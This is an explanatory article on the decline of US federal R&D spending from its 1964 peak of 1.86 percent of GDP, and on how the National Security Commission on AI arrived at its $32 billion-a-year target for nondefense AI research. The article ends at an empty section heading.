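# The 1964 peak in US federal research spending and the National Security Commission on AI's case for $32 billion a year

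## Federal research spending as a share of GDP, 1953 to today

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged Congress to spend at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development and to raise nondefense funding for AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission pointed to the long decline in federal research and development spending as a share of GDP. That share peaked at 1.86 percent in 1964, during the space race with the Soviet Union, and has since fallen by about two thirds.

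### What the federal research share measures

Research and development (R&D) covers work to gain knowledge and to turn it into products. The official US figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an office within the National Science Foundation. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) takes its definitions from the Frascati Manual, an international handbook for research statistics, which has three categories. Basic research seeks new knowledge of how things work, with no use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make a new product or process, or to improve an old one. A chemist who studies how ceramics break down in extreme heat is doing basic research. If she looks for a ceramic that could protect a spacecraft on re-entry, she is doing applied research.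 The engineers who then build and test the heat shield are doing development.

Development cost about twice as much as basic and applied research combined in 2023. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) divides the $937 billion of R&D performed in the United States that year into $625 billion for development, $174 billion for applied research and $138 billion for basic research.

The federal research share is the amount the federal government spends on R&D, whoever carries it out, divided by GDP, the value of the final goods and services the country produces in a year. It includes development, so a large weapons or rocket program can change it substantially. The commission's 1 percent target applies to this ratio, since NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) uses the term "federally funded R&D". The share was last that high in 1990.

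NCSES builds its figures by surveying the organizations that do the research (companies, universities, government laboratories and nonprofits) and asking where the money came from. It can therefore break down the national total by who paid for the research or by who did it. Most mistakes in using this statistic come from confusing the two.

### The rise to 1964 and the fall after it

NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) gives yearly figures by funding source from 1953 to 2023, and the 2026 release adds an estimate for 2024. Conor Gowder gave the 2024 total in March 2026, writing for SSTI, an organization that follows research statistics.

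| Year | Federally funded R&D, % of GDP | Business-funded R&D, % of GDP | All US R&D, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 1957 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 2.09 |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| 1990 | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.55 |
| 2017 | 0.62 | 1.97 | 2.82 |
| 2022 | 0.63 | 2.59 | 3.43 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 0.63 | 2.54 | 3.39 |

(Universities, state governments and nonprofits pay for the small remainder.)

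About half of the rise from 1953 to 1964 was over by the end of 1957. Accounts of the rise usually start with Sputnik, but the Soviet Union launched the satellite only in October of that year, too late for it to have had much to do with this early growth. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D* shows that the sums agencies legally committed rose from $2.0 billion in fiscal 1955 to $3.9 billion in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. In those years the armed forces were developing their first long-range ballistic missiles, and War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) puts defense at about 85 percent of federal R&D in the Sputnik era. Sputnik then sped up the rise, and commitments reached $4.6 billion in fiscal 1958 and $6.7 billion in fiscal 1959, a 46 percent increase in one year.

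The final rise, from 1.69 percent of GDP in 1961 to 1.86 percent in 1964, was mostly due to Apollo, the program to land people on the Moon. NCSES's *Inflation-Adjusted Federal Budget Authority for R&D Totals $151 Billion in FY 2025* (2024) breaks down federal R&D by purpose. In 2017 dollars, R&D for space flight rose from $5 billion in fiscal 1961 to $26 billion in fiscal 1964, accounting for $21 billion of a $30 billion total increase. Defense R&D rose only from $45 billion to $48 billion.

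Space flight R&D peaked at $30 billion in fiscal 1965 and 1966, then fell to $10 billion by fiscal 1975 as Apollo's development costs declined. Defense R&D fell from $45 billion to $36 billion over the same decade. The economy kept growing, and federal research spending dropped to 1.10 percent of GDP in 1975. Roughly three fifths of the decline from 1964 to today had happened by then.

The share then changed more slowly and less evenly. It recovered to 1.21 percent in the mid-1980s. *Federal Support for Research and Development* (Campbell 2007), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, attributes this recovery to the defense buildup of that decade. The share fell to 0.66 percent by 2000 as defense research contracted after the Cold War, rose to 0.87 percent in 2009 partly because of that year's economic stimulus, and fell to 0.62 percent in 2017. It has stayed between 0.62 and 0.69 percent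 since. Any description of this trend depends heavily on the starting year. Campbell found that federal R&D spending grew, on average, as fast as the economy from 1953 to 2004, and the NCSES figures for those two years are almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.74 percent.

Business funding barely moved relative to GDP in the 1960s and 1970s, overtook federal funding in 1980, and roughly tripled as a share of GDP between 1964 and 2024. Companies paid for 31 percent of US R&D in 1964 and 75 percent in 2022, while the federal share fell from 67 percent to 18 percent. Business funding dipped slightly after 2022, partly because some companies revised their survey answers in 2023 to remove spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. Total R&D funding fell to 2.07 percent of GDP in 1978, did not pass its 1964 level until 2017, and is now well above it, even though federal funding has shrunk relative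 to GDP.

### The same spending in dollars and as a share

Federal research spending can rise even as its share of GDP falls. The comparison below shows this using dollar amounts from NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector* and GDP figures from NCSES's *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*. It uses 2022 because the 2023 figures in those tables are estimates.

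| | 1964 | 2022 | 2022 as a multiple of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded R&D, current dollars | $12.8 billion | $164.5 billion | 12.9 |
| Federally funded R&D, 2017 dollars | $78.4 billion | $139.4 billion | 1.78 |
| GDP, current dollars | $685 billion | $26,007 billion | 38.0 |
| GDP, 2017 dollars | $4,205 billion | $22,035 billion | 5.24 |
| Federal research share | 1.86% | 0.63% | 0.34 |

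Current dollars are the sums people actually paid at the time. On that measure federal R&D spending grew almost thirteenfold, but most of the growth is inflation. To take the inflation out, NCSES divides each year's amount by a price index for the whole economy, the GDP deflator, which equals 1 in 2017. The index was 0.1628 in 1964 and 1.180 in 2022, so $12.77 billion becomes $78.4 billion and $164.5 billion becomes $139.4 billion. Real spending rose by 78 percent. (The index follows prices in general and not the salaries of scientists or the cost of their equipment, so this is only an approximate guide to how much more research the money bought.)

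The share fell because the economy grew much faster than federal research spending. Between 1964 and 2022, real federal R&D spending rose by about 1 percent a year and real GDP by about 2.9 percent a year. Over those 58 years, spending grew by a factor of 1.78 and GDP by a factor of 5.24, so the share fell from 1.86 percent to 0.63 percent. Keeping the share at its 1964 level would have taken about $484 billion in 2022, nearly three times what the government spent.

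Measured in 2017 dollars, federal R&D spending fell by a fifth between 1966 and 1975 and did not regain its 1966 level until 1983. The government now spends more on research in real terms than it did in 1964, but a much smaller share of GDP. NCSES estimates that spending in 2024 was $148 billion in real terms and that its share of GDP was 0.63 percent.

### Research the government pays for and research it performs

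Most federally funded R&D takes place outside the government. According to *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), the money goes to the government's own laboratories, to federally funded research centers such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and, through grants and contracts, to universities, companies and nonprofits. Outside organizations run the research centers almost entirely on federal money. In its figures by performer, NCSES counts only the laboratories and the research centers as "federal". A rocket that a company built under a NASA contract therefore counts as federal R&D in the figures by funder and as business R&D in the figures by performer.

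In 1964 the federal government paid for R&D worth 1.86 percent of GDP, three times the 0.62 percent it performed itself.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reported in April 2026 that federal R&D intensity (R&D relative to GDP) had dropped from 0.62 percent in 1964 to 0.28 percent in 2024. These figures count the R&D performed in federal laboratories and research centers, not all the R&D the government funded. The NCSES column for that work shows 0.62 percent for 1964 and 0.27 percent for 2023. ITIF took its numbers from Gowder, who broke the total down by performer and explained in a note what "Federal" covered, but ITIF's commentary omits the explanation. ITIF's business figures, a rise from 1.9 to 2.6 percent of GDP, also count R&D by who performed it. The growth looks modest because the 1964 figure includes all the missile and space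 work that companies did at the government's expense.

The two series are even easier to mix up because 0.62 appears in both. ITIF's *Dwindling Federal Support for R&D* (2018) used the figures by funder and correctly gave the federal share for 2017 as 0.62 percent. It called this the lowest level since 1955, but in the current NCSES series the 2017 share is lower than in any year from 1953 to 2016. Anyone who compared the 1964 figure ITIF published in 2026 with the 2017 figure it published in 2018 would find no decline.

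About three quarters of the drop in federal research spending as a share of GDP came from federally funded work in companies, which fell from 1.06 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.12 percent in 2022. Companies carried out 57 percent of federally funded R&D in 1964, compared with 33 percent for federal laboratories and research centers and 8 percent for universities. By 2022 companies carried out 20 percent, the laboratories and centers 43 percent, and universities 30 percent. Companies are also the only large category in which real spending is lower than in 1964, having fallen from $45 billion to $27 billion in 2017 dollars. Federally funded research at universities rose from $6 billion to $42 billion over the same period, growing slightly faster than the economy.

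Two other differences between sources are smaller, and neither comes close to explaining a fall of 1.2 percentage points. First, agencies and performers do not always report the same amounts. For 2009, according to NCSES, agencies reported committing $141 billion to R&D, while performers reported $127 billion of federal funding, a gap of about 0.1 percent of GDP. Better survey methods have since narrowed the gap. Second, since 2016 NCSES has excluded late-stage engineering on products about to enter production from its count of the government's own R&D. That removed $5 billion to $7 billion a year at first, or about 0.03 percent of GDP.

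Budget documents may also differ in whether they give obligations (legal commitments to spend) or outlays (money that has left the Treasury). For fiscal 2024, NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* (2026) reports obligations of $194.2 billion, while Campbell and colleagues give outlays of $178.9 billion. The preliminary obligations figure for fiscal 2025 is $194.1 billion, down 2.3 percent after inflation, which in a growing economy suggests a share of GDP slightly below 0.63 percent.

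*Innovation and National Security*, a 2019 task force report from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two different peaks for federal R&D as a share of GDP. Schmidt, the AI commission's chair, was a member of the task force. The report's foreword puts the peak "above 2 percent in the 1970s", while its introduction puts it at 1.86 percent in 1964. The introduction is right. In the NCSES series, the highest figure for the 1970s is 1.40 percent, in 1970, and no year on record reaches 2 percent.

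## The commission's argument and the $32 billion target

Congress asked the commission how the United States should develop AI to meet its security and defense needs. Members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was Schmidt's vice chair. The other 13 included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell cloud computing, which the commission wanted the government to provide to researchers. Moore and Horvitz abstained on the chapter about AI research because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

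That chapter is the eleventh in the final report, which the commission released on March 1, 2021. Three other documents show how the commission arrived at its figures: a draft from that January, a "blueprint for action" that accompanies the published chapter, and a table of yearly amounts in an appendix.

### From competition with China to federal research money

The commission began its argument with China, warning in the executive summary of its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade and that advances in AI bring "significant first-mover advantages". In its *Draft Final Report* (2021), the commission also said that even large technology companies cannot be expected to match the resources of the Chinese state.

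This argument is in some tension with the commission's statement, also in the draft, that AI tools spread quickly through open-source software and cheap cloud computing. If so, part of any lead in published research soon passes to rivals, including China. But the commission thought that putting AI to use is harder than copying it, and that engineering would matter as much as scientific breakthroughs. That is a reason to fund engineering as well as science, and the commission designed a new agency to do so.

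The commission then turned to universities, which it saw as the foundation of the US lead in basic AI research. It cited a 2020 study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 131 AI professors leaving for industry between 2004 and 2018 and another 90 who took industry jobs while staying on part-time. In 2019, 57 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry. The commission blamed pay, paperwork and the better computers and data that companies could offer. Federal grants can help with computers and data, but they do little to offset company salaries several times higher than a professor's.

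The best evidence of a funding shortage comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science. Its officials told the commission how much highly rated AI research they had turned down.

| | Core AI research NSF funded | Highly rated proposals it could not fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $122 million | $174 million |
| 2018 | $165 million | $185 million |
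| 2019 | $188 million | $178 million |

In the blueprint, NSCAI reported that NSF and the Department of Agriculture also funded seven AI research institutes in 2020 and had to pass over more than 30 others that reviewers thought worth supporting. But NSF was already meeting more of the demand shown in the table, up from 41 percent in 2017 to 51 percent in 2019.

The commission also described a shortage of computing, borrowing the term "compute divide" from Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who had used it for the gap between large companies and elite universities on one side and less wealthy universities on the other. The gap between universities and industry has lasted. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* contrasted the one to eight chips available to academic researchers with the thousands in use at companies.

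The commission also argued that companies would neglect research that had no obvious commercial use, and cited machine learning as an example. Two decades earlier, the field had seemed to have little commercial promise, and federal grants had kept it going. Through the lean years of the 1990s, for instance, NSF supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

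The commission contrasted all this with federal spending on AI research. Agencies outside the Defense Department spent about $1 billion in fiscal 2020, and the Trump administration proposed $1.5 billion for fiscal 2021. The commission thought this was far too little for such a fast-growing field. Its evidence makes a good case for spending more, but it asked for tens of billions of dollars a year when the gaps it documented were in the hundreds of millions.

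### Where the 1964 peak comes in

That argument does not depend on the space race. NSCAI introduces the history with the 1 percent target, and the January draft puts it in a footnote. The footnote lists what "the U.S." spent on R&D as a share of GDP in 1953, 1957, 1964 and 2017, with figures almost identical to those in the NCSES series.

These shares cover only federal spending. Read literally, the footnote would mean that American research had shrunk by two thirds relative to the economy, when it had grown slightly. The error matters because the commission wanted the 1 percent to reinforce "a base of innovation across scientific fields", and whether that base had weakened depends partly on whether private research counts toward it.

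The blueprint repeats the 1 percent target without the historical figures. The target is a little over half the 1964 share, so the commission was not asking for a return to the peak. The 1964 figure shows only that the government once spent a much larger share. Neither document includes a calculation to support the choice of 1 percent.

To support its call for a new technology agency, NSCAI's blueprint cites a different Cold War precedent, Congress's great expansion of NSF after Sputnik. It quotes an NSF history that puts the agency's appropriation at $40 million in fiscal 1958, $134 million in fiscal 1959 and nearly $500 million by 1968. The history calls fiscal 1958 the year before Sputnik, but the launch came a few months into that fiscal year. NSF's expansion is a closer precedent for AI research than the 1964 peak, because NSF mainly pays for research at universities, while the peak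 was due in large part to missiles and Moon rockets.

NSCAI wrote in its executive summary that the AI race is "not like the space race to the moon". The passage is about the technology, which the commission thought too broad to compare with any single breakthrough, or even with electricity. That view is compatible with admiring how Congress paid for science after Sputnik, but it makes the spending peak of the Moon race harder to use as a guide to what AI needs, and the commission largely avoided using it that way. Schmidt's later think tank was less careful in SCSP (2024), which moved the decline into the main text and called it steady, although the share rose in the 1980s and again in the 2000s.

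### How the commission reached $32 billion

In the draft, NSCAI instead explained the $32 billion as an amount that would bring AI funding close to what the government spends on biomedical research. It noted that the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had grown from $30 billion in 2010 to $41 billion in 2020, so the target was about three quarters of the NIH budget at the time. The comparison conveys how important the commission thought AI was, but it does not show that AI research could use as much money as medical research, which has to pay for things like clinical trials.

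Doubling $1 billion five times also gives $32 billion. In the blueprint, the commission asked Congress to double funding every year "from the baseline of $1 billion in Fiscal Year 2020" and to reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026. Doubling every year from 2020 would reach that amount in 2025, a year early. The yearly amounts in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* resolve this mismatch by starting a year later. The table below compares them with a literal doubling and with the budget for the proposed new agency, the National Technology Foundation.

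| Fiscal year | Doubling from $1 billion in 2020 | Commission's schedule for nondefense AI research | National Technology Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion | | |
| 2021 | $2 billion | | |
| 2022 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $8 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $16 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $15 billion |
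| 2026 | $64 billion | $32 billion | $20 billion |

The later start makes sense because fiscal 2021 was already five months old when the report came out, so 2022 was the first budget the commission could hope to influence. The schedule adds up to $62 billion over five years. Congress did not follow it. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts nondefense AI research funding in fiscal 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission proposed for that year.

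Other groups proposed different sums at about the same time. VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding* reported that the president's science advisers wanted $10 billion by 2030, while the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wanted $25 billion by 2025. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion in ten years requires growth of about 26 percent a year, while the commission's target requires about 78 percent a year from 2020 to 2026.

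The $32 billion target equals only 0.12 percent of 2022 GDP. Keeping federal R&D at its 1964 share of GDP would have taken about $320 billion more than the government spent that year, so meeting the AI target in full would have closed about a tenth of the gap. The AI target and the target of raising federal R&D to 1 percent of GDP therefore need separate arguments. Someone could accept the entire case for AI research and see no reason to support the 1 percent target, or support the 1 percent target and want most of that spending to go to energy or medicine.

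The commission tied very little of the $32 billion to specific programs. For fiscal 2026 it proposed $125 million for awards to individual AI researchers, $250 million for awards to teams, $30 million for shared computing, and $25 million each for a data program and a public network of knowledge databases. These total $455 million, or 1.4 percent of the target. It also wanted 30 more AI institutes at a total cost of $600 million, but that money would have come in fiscal 2022 to 2024. This request closely fitted the evidence, since reviewers had approved more than 30 institutes that went unfunded. Agencies would have had to find uses for the rest of the $32 billion, and the new foundation would have received the largest share.

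### The National Technology Foundation and the 1 percent target

The commission wanted the foundation to develop ideas that already worked in a laboratory into products companies could sell. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does this for the military, and the commission thought no civilian agency did it on a comparable scale. The foundation would award grants and contracts, run prize competitions, and let program managers in a DARPA-style unit back projects on their own judgment. Its budget would reach $20 billion by fiscal 2026, more than twice the $8.5 billion NSF had in fiscal 2021.

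To justify that size, NSCAI said that development costs more than basic science and that five companies had spent $80.5 billion "on AI R&D alone" in 2018. The $80.5 billion figure looks like an error, because it is close to what the companies spent on R&D of every kind that year. According to their annual reports, Amazon spent roughly $29 billion, Alphabet $21 billion, Microsoft $15 billion, Facebook $10 billion and IBM $5 billion, for a total of about $80 billion.

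The foundation's budget partly overlaps with the $32 billion. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that some of the AI funding would go through the foundation. That funding could not have made up the foundation's whole budget, because the foundation would also cover seven other fields, including biotechnology and quantum computing, and its planned budget was larger than the entire nondefense AI line in both fiscal 2023 and 2024. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) put the cost of the commission's proposals at more than $170 billion and called them "aspirational". That total includes both the foundation's budget and the nondefense AI line in full, so it counts the overlap twice.

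To reach the target of 1 percent of GDP, the commission suggested raising annual federal R&D spending by about $15 billion each year for five years, a total increase of $75 billion. That would have roughly met the target if GDP had not grown. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so 1 percent was $210 billion. At the shares of GDP recorded since 2017, federal R&D would have been between $130 billion and $145 billion, and adding $75 billion would have raised it to between $205 billion and $220 billion.

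A target set as a share of GDP rises with GDP, and a fixed number of dollars each year does not keep up with it. GDP reached $26 trillion in 2022, partly through inflation, and 1 percent of that is $260 billion. The commission's increases would have fallen at least $40 billion short of that amount, and they would not have been complete until about 2026, when the economy was larger still.

### Whether researchers could have absorbed the money

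After Sputnik, Congress showed that it could expand a research agency very quickly by more than tripling NSF's appropriation in a single year. But growth averaged only about 16 percent a year after that, and about 29 percent a year over the whole decade. The commission wanted AI funding to double four times in a row after fiscal 2022. The last doubling alone would have added $16 billion, nearly twice NSF's entire budget.

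A research budget can grow much faster than the number of people able to do the research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most R&D spending goes to salaries and that the supply of scientists and engineers responds slowly to higher pay. Using US wage data, he found that increases in federal R&D spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay significantly, particularly in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Standard estimates of what R&D policy achieves might therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that get no federal money.

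For example, if a budget spent entirely on salaries doubles while pay rises by 30 percent, it buys only 54 percent more research time, because 2 divided by 1.3 is 1.54.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Goolsbee's data come from decades when the federal government paid for a large part of all American research and could change pay across whole professions. By 2021 companies were setting the pay of AI researchers. A federal program of $1 billion or $2 billion would probably have had little effect on that pay, but a $32 billion program might well have changed it. The commission's evidence on departing professors suggests that AI researchers were already in short supply.

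The NIH budget is a second warning. Congress doubled it between 1998 and 2003, about 15 percent a year, and then growth stopped. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused serious adjustment problems, especially for younger researchers. Part of the trouble is that grants run for several years, so awards made in a boom tie up later budgets just as the people hired in the boom start applying for their own grants.

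The commission used NIH as its guide to how large AI funding should be, but ignored what NIH's experience showed about the speed of growth. Its schedule for AI research ends at $32 billion in fiscal 2026, with no plan for the following year. If funding had stayed at that level, growth would have fallen from 100 percent to zero in a year, a much sharper slowdown than NIH went through.

The commission could have replied that some of the money would have increased the number of researchers. In its blueprint, it called for more fellowships for students and for professors who might otherwise leave, and it separately proposed a one-time $8.2 billion for education. It also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards. The unfunded NSF proposals are further evidence of spare capacity, at least for a first increase.

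The main weakness of this reply is timing. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so students who started on new fellowships in fiscal 2022 would have finished about when the schedule ended. Immigration could have worked faster, but it required a separate act of Congress. The unfunded core AI proposals of 2019 were worth $178 million, while the schedule called for spending to rise about $1 billion above the fiscal 2020 level in its first year.

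Computing is the better answer, because an agency can buy chips or cloud time without waiting for anyone to graduate, and university researchers were short of both. A budget spent largely on computing might therefore have grown quickly. But the commission initially set aside only $30 million a year for its shared computing resource, which companies would add to and which would expand later. For three chip research programs, the commission noted that funding should rise each year "as absorptive capacity increases", but it attached no such condition to the AI money.

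## Whether the 1964 peak is a sound yardstick

As a share of the economy, federal R&D spending is about a third of what it was in 1964. This decline means spending is too low only if the 1964 level was roughly right or the country still needs the kind of work that shrank. The commission gave the comparison little weight, though others have relied on it heavily.

ITIF's *Federal Support for R&D Continues Its Ignominious Slide* (2019) described a five-decade decline and warned that China would overtake the United States in R&D investment by 2021. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson estimated that the decline amounted to roughly $240 billion a year in federal spending. José Luis Ricón answered both in *US Federal R&D spending decline*, posted on his blog Nintil on February 22, 2021. His post came out a week before the commission's final report, but his argument applies to anyone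 who treats the 1964 share as a standard.

### What the peak consisted of

Ricón began with the reason governments pay for research. A company that makes a discovery can rarely keep all the benefit, because some of it goes to rivals, customers and unrelated industries. Companies earn nothing from these benefits to others, which economists call spillovers, so they do less research than would be best for society. The problem is worst in basic research and mildest in development, which usually ends in something the developer can sell. A fall in federal spending on basic research is therefore more worrying than a fall in federal spending on development.

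Most of the fall was in development. Basic research also declined at first, but it recovered gradually until 2004 before declining again. When Ricón took space and defense out of the totals, the drop from the highest point to the lowest was less than twofold, compared with "almost fourfold" in the headline figures. (The shares he quotes at the start, 1.86 and 0.61 percent, are only threefold apart, so the larger drop presumably comes from the separate budget data behind his charts.)

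Defense and space clearly made up most of the peak. In 2017 dollars, they came to about $74 billion in NCSES's budget figures for fiscal 1964, compared with a federal total of $78 billion that was calculated differently.

Since then, federal R&D funding has shifted from development toward research. According to NCSES's *Since the 1950s, Federal R&D Funding Has Shifted from Development to Research* (2025), development took 65 percent of the money agencies committed to R&D and research facilities in fiscal 1956, and basic and applied research took 26 percent. By fiscal 2024, research took 49 percent and development 48 percent. Adjusted for inflation, commitments to research grew almost thirteenfold over that period, from $6.1 billion to $78.7 billion, while commitments to development grew fivefold. The narrower definition of development used since 2016 explains part of the shift but not the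 growth in research.

Ricón's method is crude because removing defense and space also removes the basic research those agencies fund. In *Ambitious, Achievable, and Sustainable*, Hourihan and Correa (2020) instead excluded development and kept research at every agency. They found that federal research was more than 30 percent below its Apollo-era peak relative to GDP. By that measure, research has still declined, though about half as much as total R&D.

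They left out development because much of it is late-stage work on equipment for the government's own use. The Defense Department accounted for 84 percent of the $61 billion federal development budget in fiscal 2018 and spent most of its share testing new systems close to full production. Such work may have few spillovers and still be worth the money. Ricón acknowledged that he had not considered whether the military needs more R&D, which is a large omission from a national security commission's point of view.

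The imbalance between fields in current spending gives the commission a better argument for AI funding than the 1964 total, which was reached during the Moon race. The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* reports that national security and biomedical research account for nearly three quarters of federal R&D. Ricón found that fields other than health had stagnated or shrunk as a share of GDP. Hourihan and Correa noted that federal funding for mathematics and computer science had been rising but remained small next to funding for the life sciences.

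### The peak, the average and the 1 percent target

Choosing the highest year on record as the baseline guarantees a shortfall. Other advocates of more spending have used an average. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Restore Federal Funding for Research and Development*, part of its 2019 task force report, called for a return to the historical average, which it put at 1.1 percent of GDP. Hourihan and Correa proposed the average for research alone, 0.44 percent of GDP, which the government had last reached in 2011. To return to that level in five years, research funding would have had to grow by 6.8 percent a year, from $82 billion in 2019 to nearly $115 billion in 2024.

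The table below compares total federal R&D in 2022 with several baselines, using the yearly shares from NCSES. The averages and dollar amounts are calculated from those shares and 2022 GDP, with the dollar amounts rounded to the nearest $5 billion.

| Baseline | Federal R&D, % of GDP | Extra spending needed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 peak | 1.86 | $320 billion |
| Average, 1953 to 2023 | 1.03 | $105 billion |
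| Commission's target | 1.00 | $95 billion |
| Average, 1970 to 2023 | 0.89 | $70 billion |
| 1953, the first year on record | 0.71 | $20 billion |

The commission's target is close to the long-run average and even closer to the share in the median year, 1991, which was 0.99 percent. The criticism that the commission picked a flattering baseline therefore applies more to how it presented the history than to the target itself.

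But an average depends on the years it covers. The one that starts in 1953 includes the whole space race, and starting in 1970 instead cuts the shortfall by a third. Hourihan and Correa wrote that their average "represents no magic number", but defended it as a level that the government had reached fairly recently and could afford to reach again. Ricón objects more generally that if spending was high in some years because of unusual events, and for motives specific to them, then neither the maximum nor an average that includes it shows what spending ought to be.

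He did concede that the peak is evidence of what the country can afford. The economy once supported federal R&D of around 2 percent of GDP, so it could presumably do so again, and the money could go to a "Space Race but for Aging" or to new materials. He called this a better argument than the appeal to historical trends. The record supports it, since federal R&D stayed at or above 1.5 percent of GDP for 11 years, from 1959 to 1969.

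Affordability depends on the rest of the budget too. Hourihan and Correa expected interest payments and mandatory programs, such as Social Security and Medicare, to take up a growing share of federal spending and leave less for research. Congress could still choose to spend 2 percent of GDP on R&D, but it would have to give up more elsewhere or raise taxes, and it would need a reason other than the 1964 figure.

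### Defense research and a nondefense target

The 1964 share covers all federal research spending, the largest part of which was defense. The $32 billion target covers only non-defense AI research, so citing the two together compares spending of different scope.

The commission's own figures are consistent. It cited the 1964 peak in support of its 1 percent target, which also covers defense, and it requested military AI research separately. AIP reported that the commission wanted the Defense Department to spend $8 billion a year on AI R&D by 2025. Adding that to the $32 billion gives $40 billion, or about 0.15 percent of 2022 GDP. Nondefense R&D in 1964 would be closer in scope to the AI target, but most of it was for space flight.

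### How Apollo differed from AI

Apollo was a single engineering project with a deadline. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the end of the decade. *Moonshot*, a working paper by Kantor and Whalley (2023) on the economic effects of the space race, reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 percent of all federal spending. NASA's contractors employed 376,700 people at the peak in 1965, about 11 times as many as the agency itself. By 1988 NASA and its contractors together had about 52,000 workers.

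Much of that decline came after NASA had working rockets and spacecraft and no longer needed to develop them. AI research has no comparable endpoint at which the government could declare success and cut the budget. The money would also have to go to different institutions. Universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA's programs in 1965, while the commission's best evidence of unmet need came from universities.

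The Council on Foreign Relations thought the Apollo model could work for broad technologies. It recommended "moonshot approaches" to AI, batteries, semiconductors and several other fields, with agencies, companies and universities working together on pressing security problems. Schmidt and Work, the chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, used "moonshot" more narrowly. In the letter introducing the commission's report, they applied it to goals that AI might help reach, such as discovering vaccines.

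This is a reasonable way to organize some AI research, because a program with a specific goal can have a budget and an end date. But the right budget depends on the goal, and the cost of reaching the Moon is no guide to the cost of a secure computer network or a new vaccine.

### What the space race did for the economy

The peak might still support the case for research spending if the money had brought wide economic gains. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested whether NASA's contracts brought such gains. The main difficulty was that NASA looked for contractors that already had promising technology, and those companies might have grown quickly anyway.

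To get around this, they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to list the technologies that a space race required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in those technologies. Because the list came from Soviet work, it did not depend on NASA's choice of contractors. They compared manufacturing in those places and industries with manufacturing elsewhere, using data on large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. The two groups had followed similar trends before the space race.

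Kantor gave the main results in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Employment, capital and value added (the value of output minus the materials and services bought to make it) grew by roughly 35 to 50 percent in the favored industries relative to others. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. The contractors grew but did not become much more productive. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s, so larger gains do not seem to have been merely delayed.

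Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes* compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The exact figure deserves some caution because Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put it at $1.60 and concluded that NASA contracts raised output about as much as other government spending. The published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the effects as "only modest". Both versions found no local technological spillovers.

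The study could have missed some benefits. It covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers, as well as technology that spread abroad. The 2023 draft therefore calls its estimates of spillovers likely lower bounds. Because it compares places, the study also cannot detect benefits that reached all of them equally, such as better weather forecasts from satellites.

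Kantor attributes the weak spillovers to the fact that Apollo's engineers combined and sped up ideas that already existed. Whalley said the Moon program should be valued by how much reaching the Moon was worth. He contrasted it with general-purpose technologies such as AI, which companies take time to learn to use and whose long-run effects one would expect to be larger. The results are a reason to doubt that federal money spent as it was in 1964 would do much for growth, but they are weak evidence about research on AI.

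### The argument from returns

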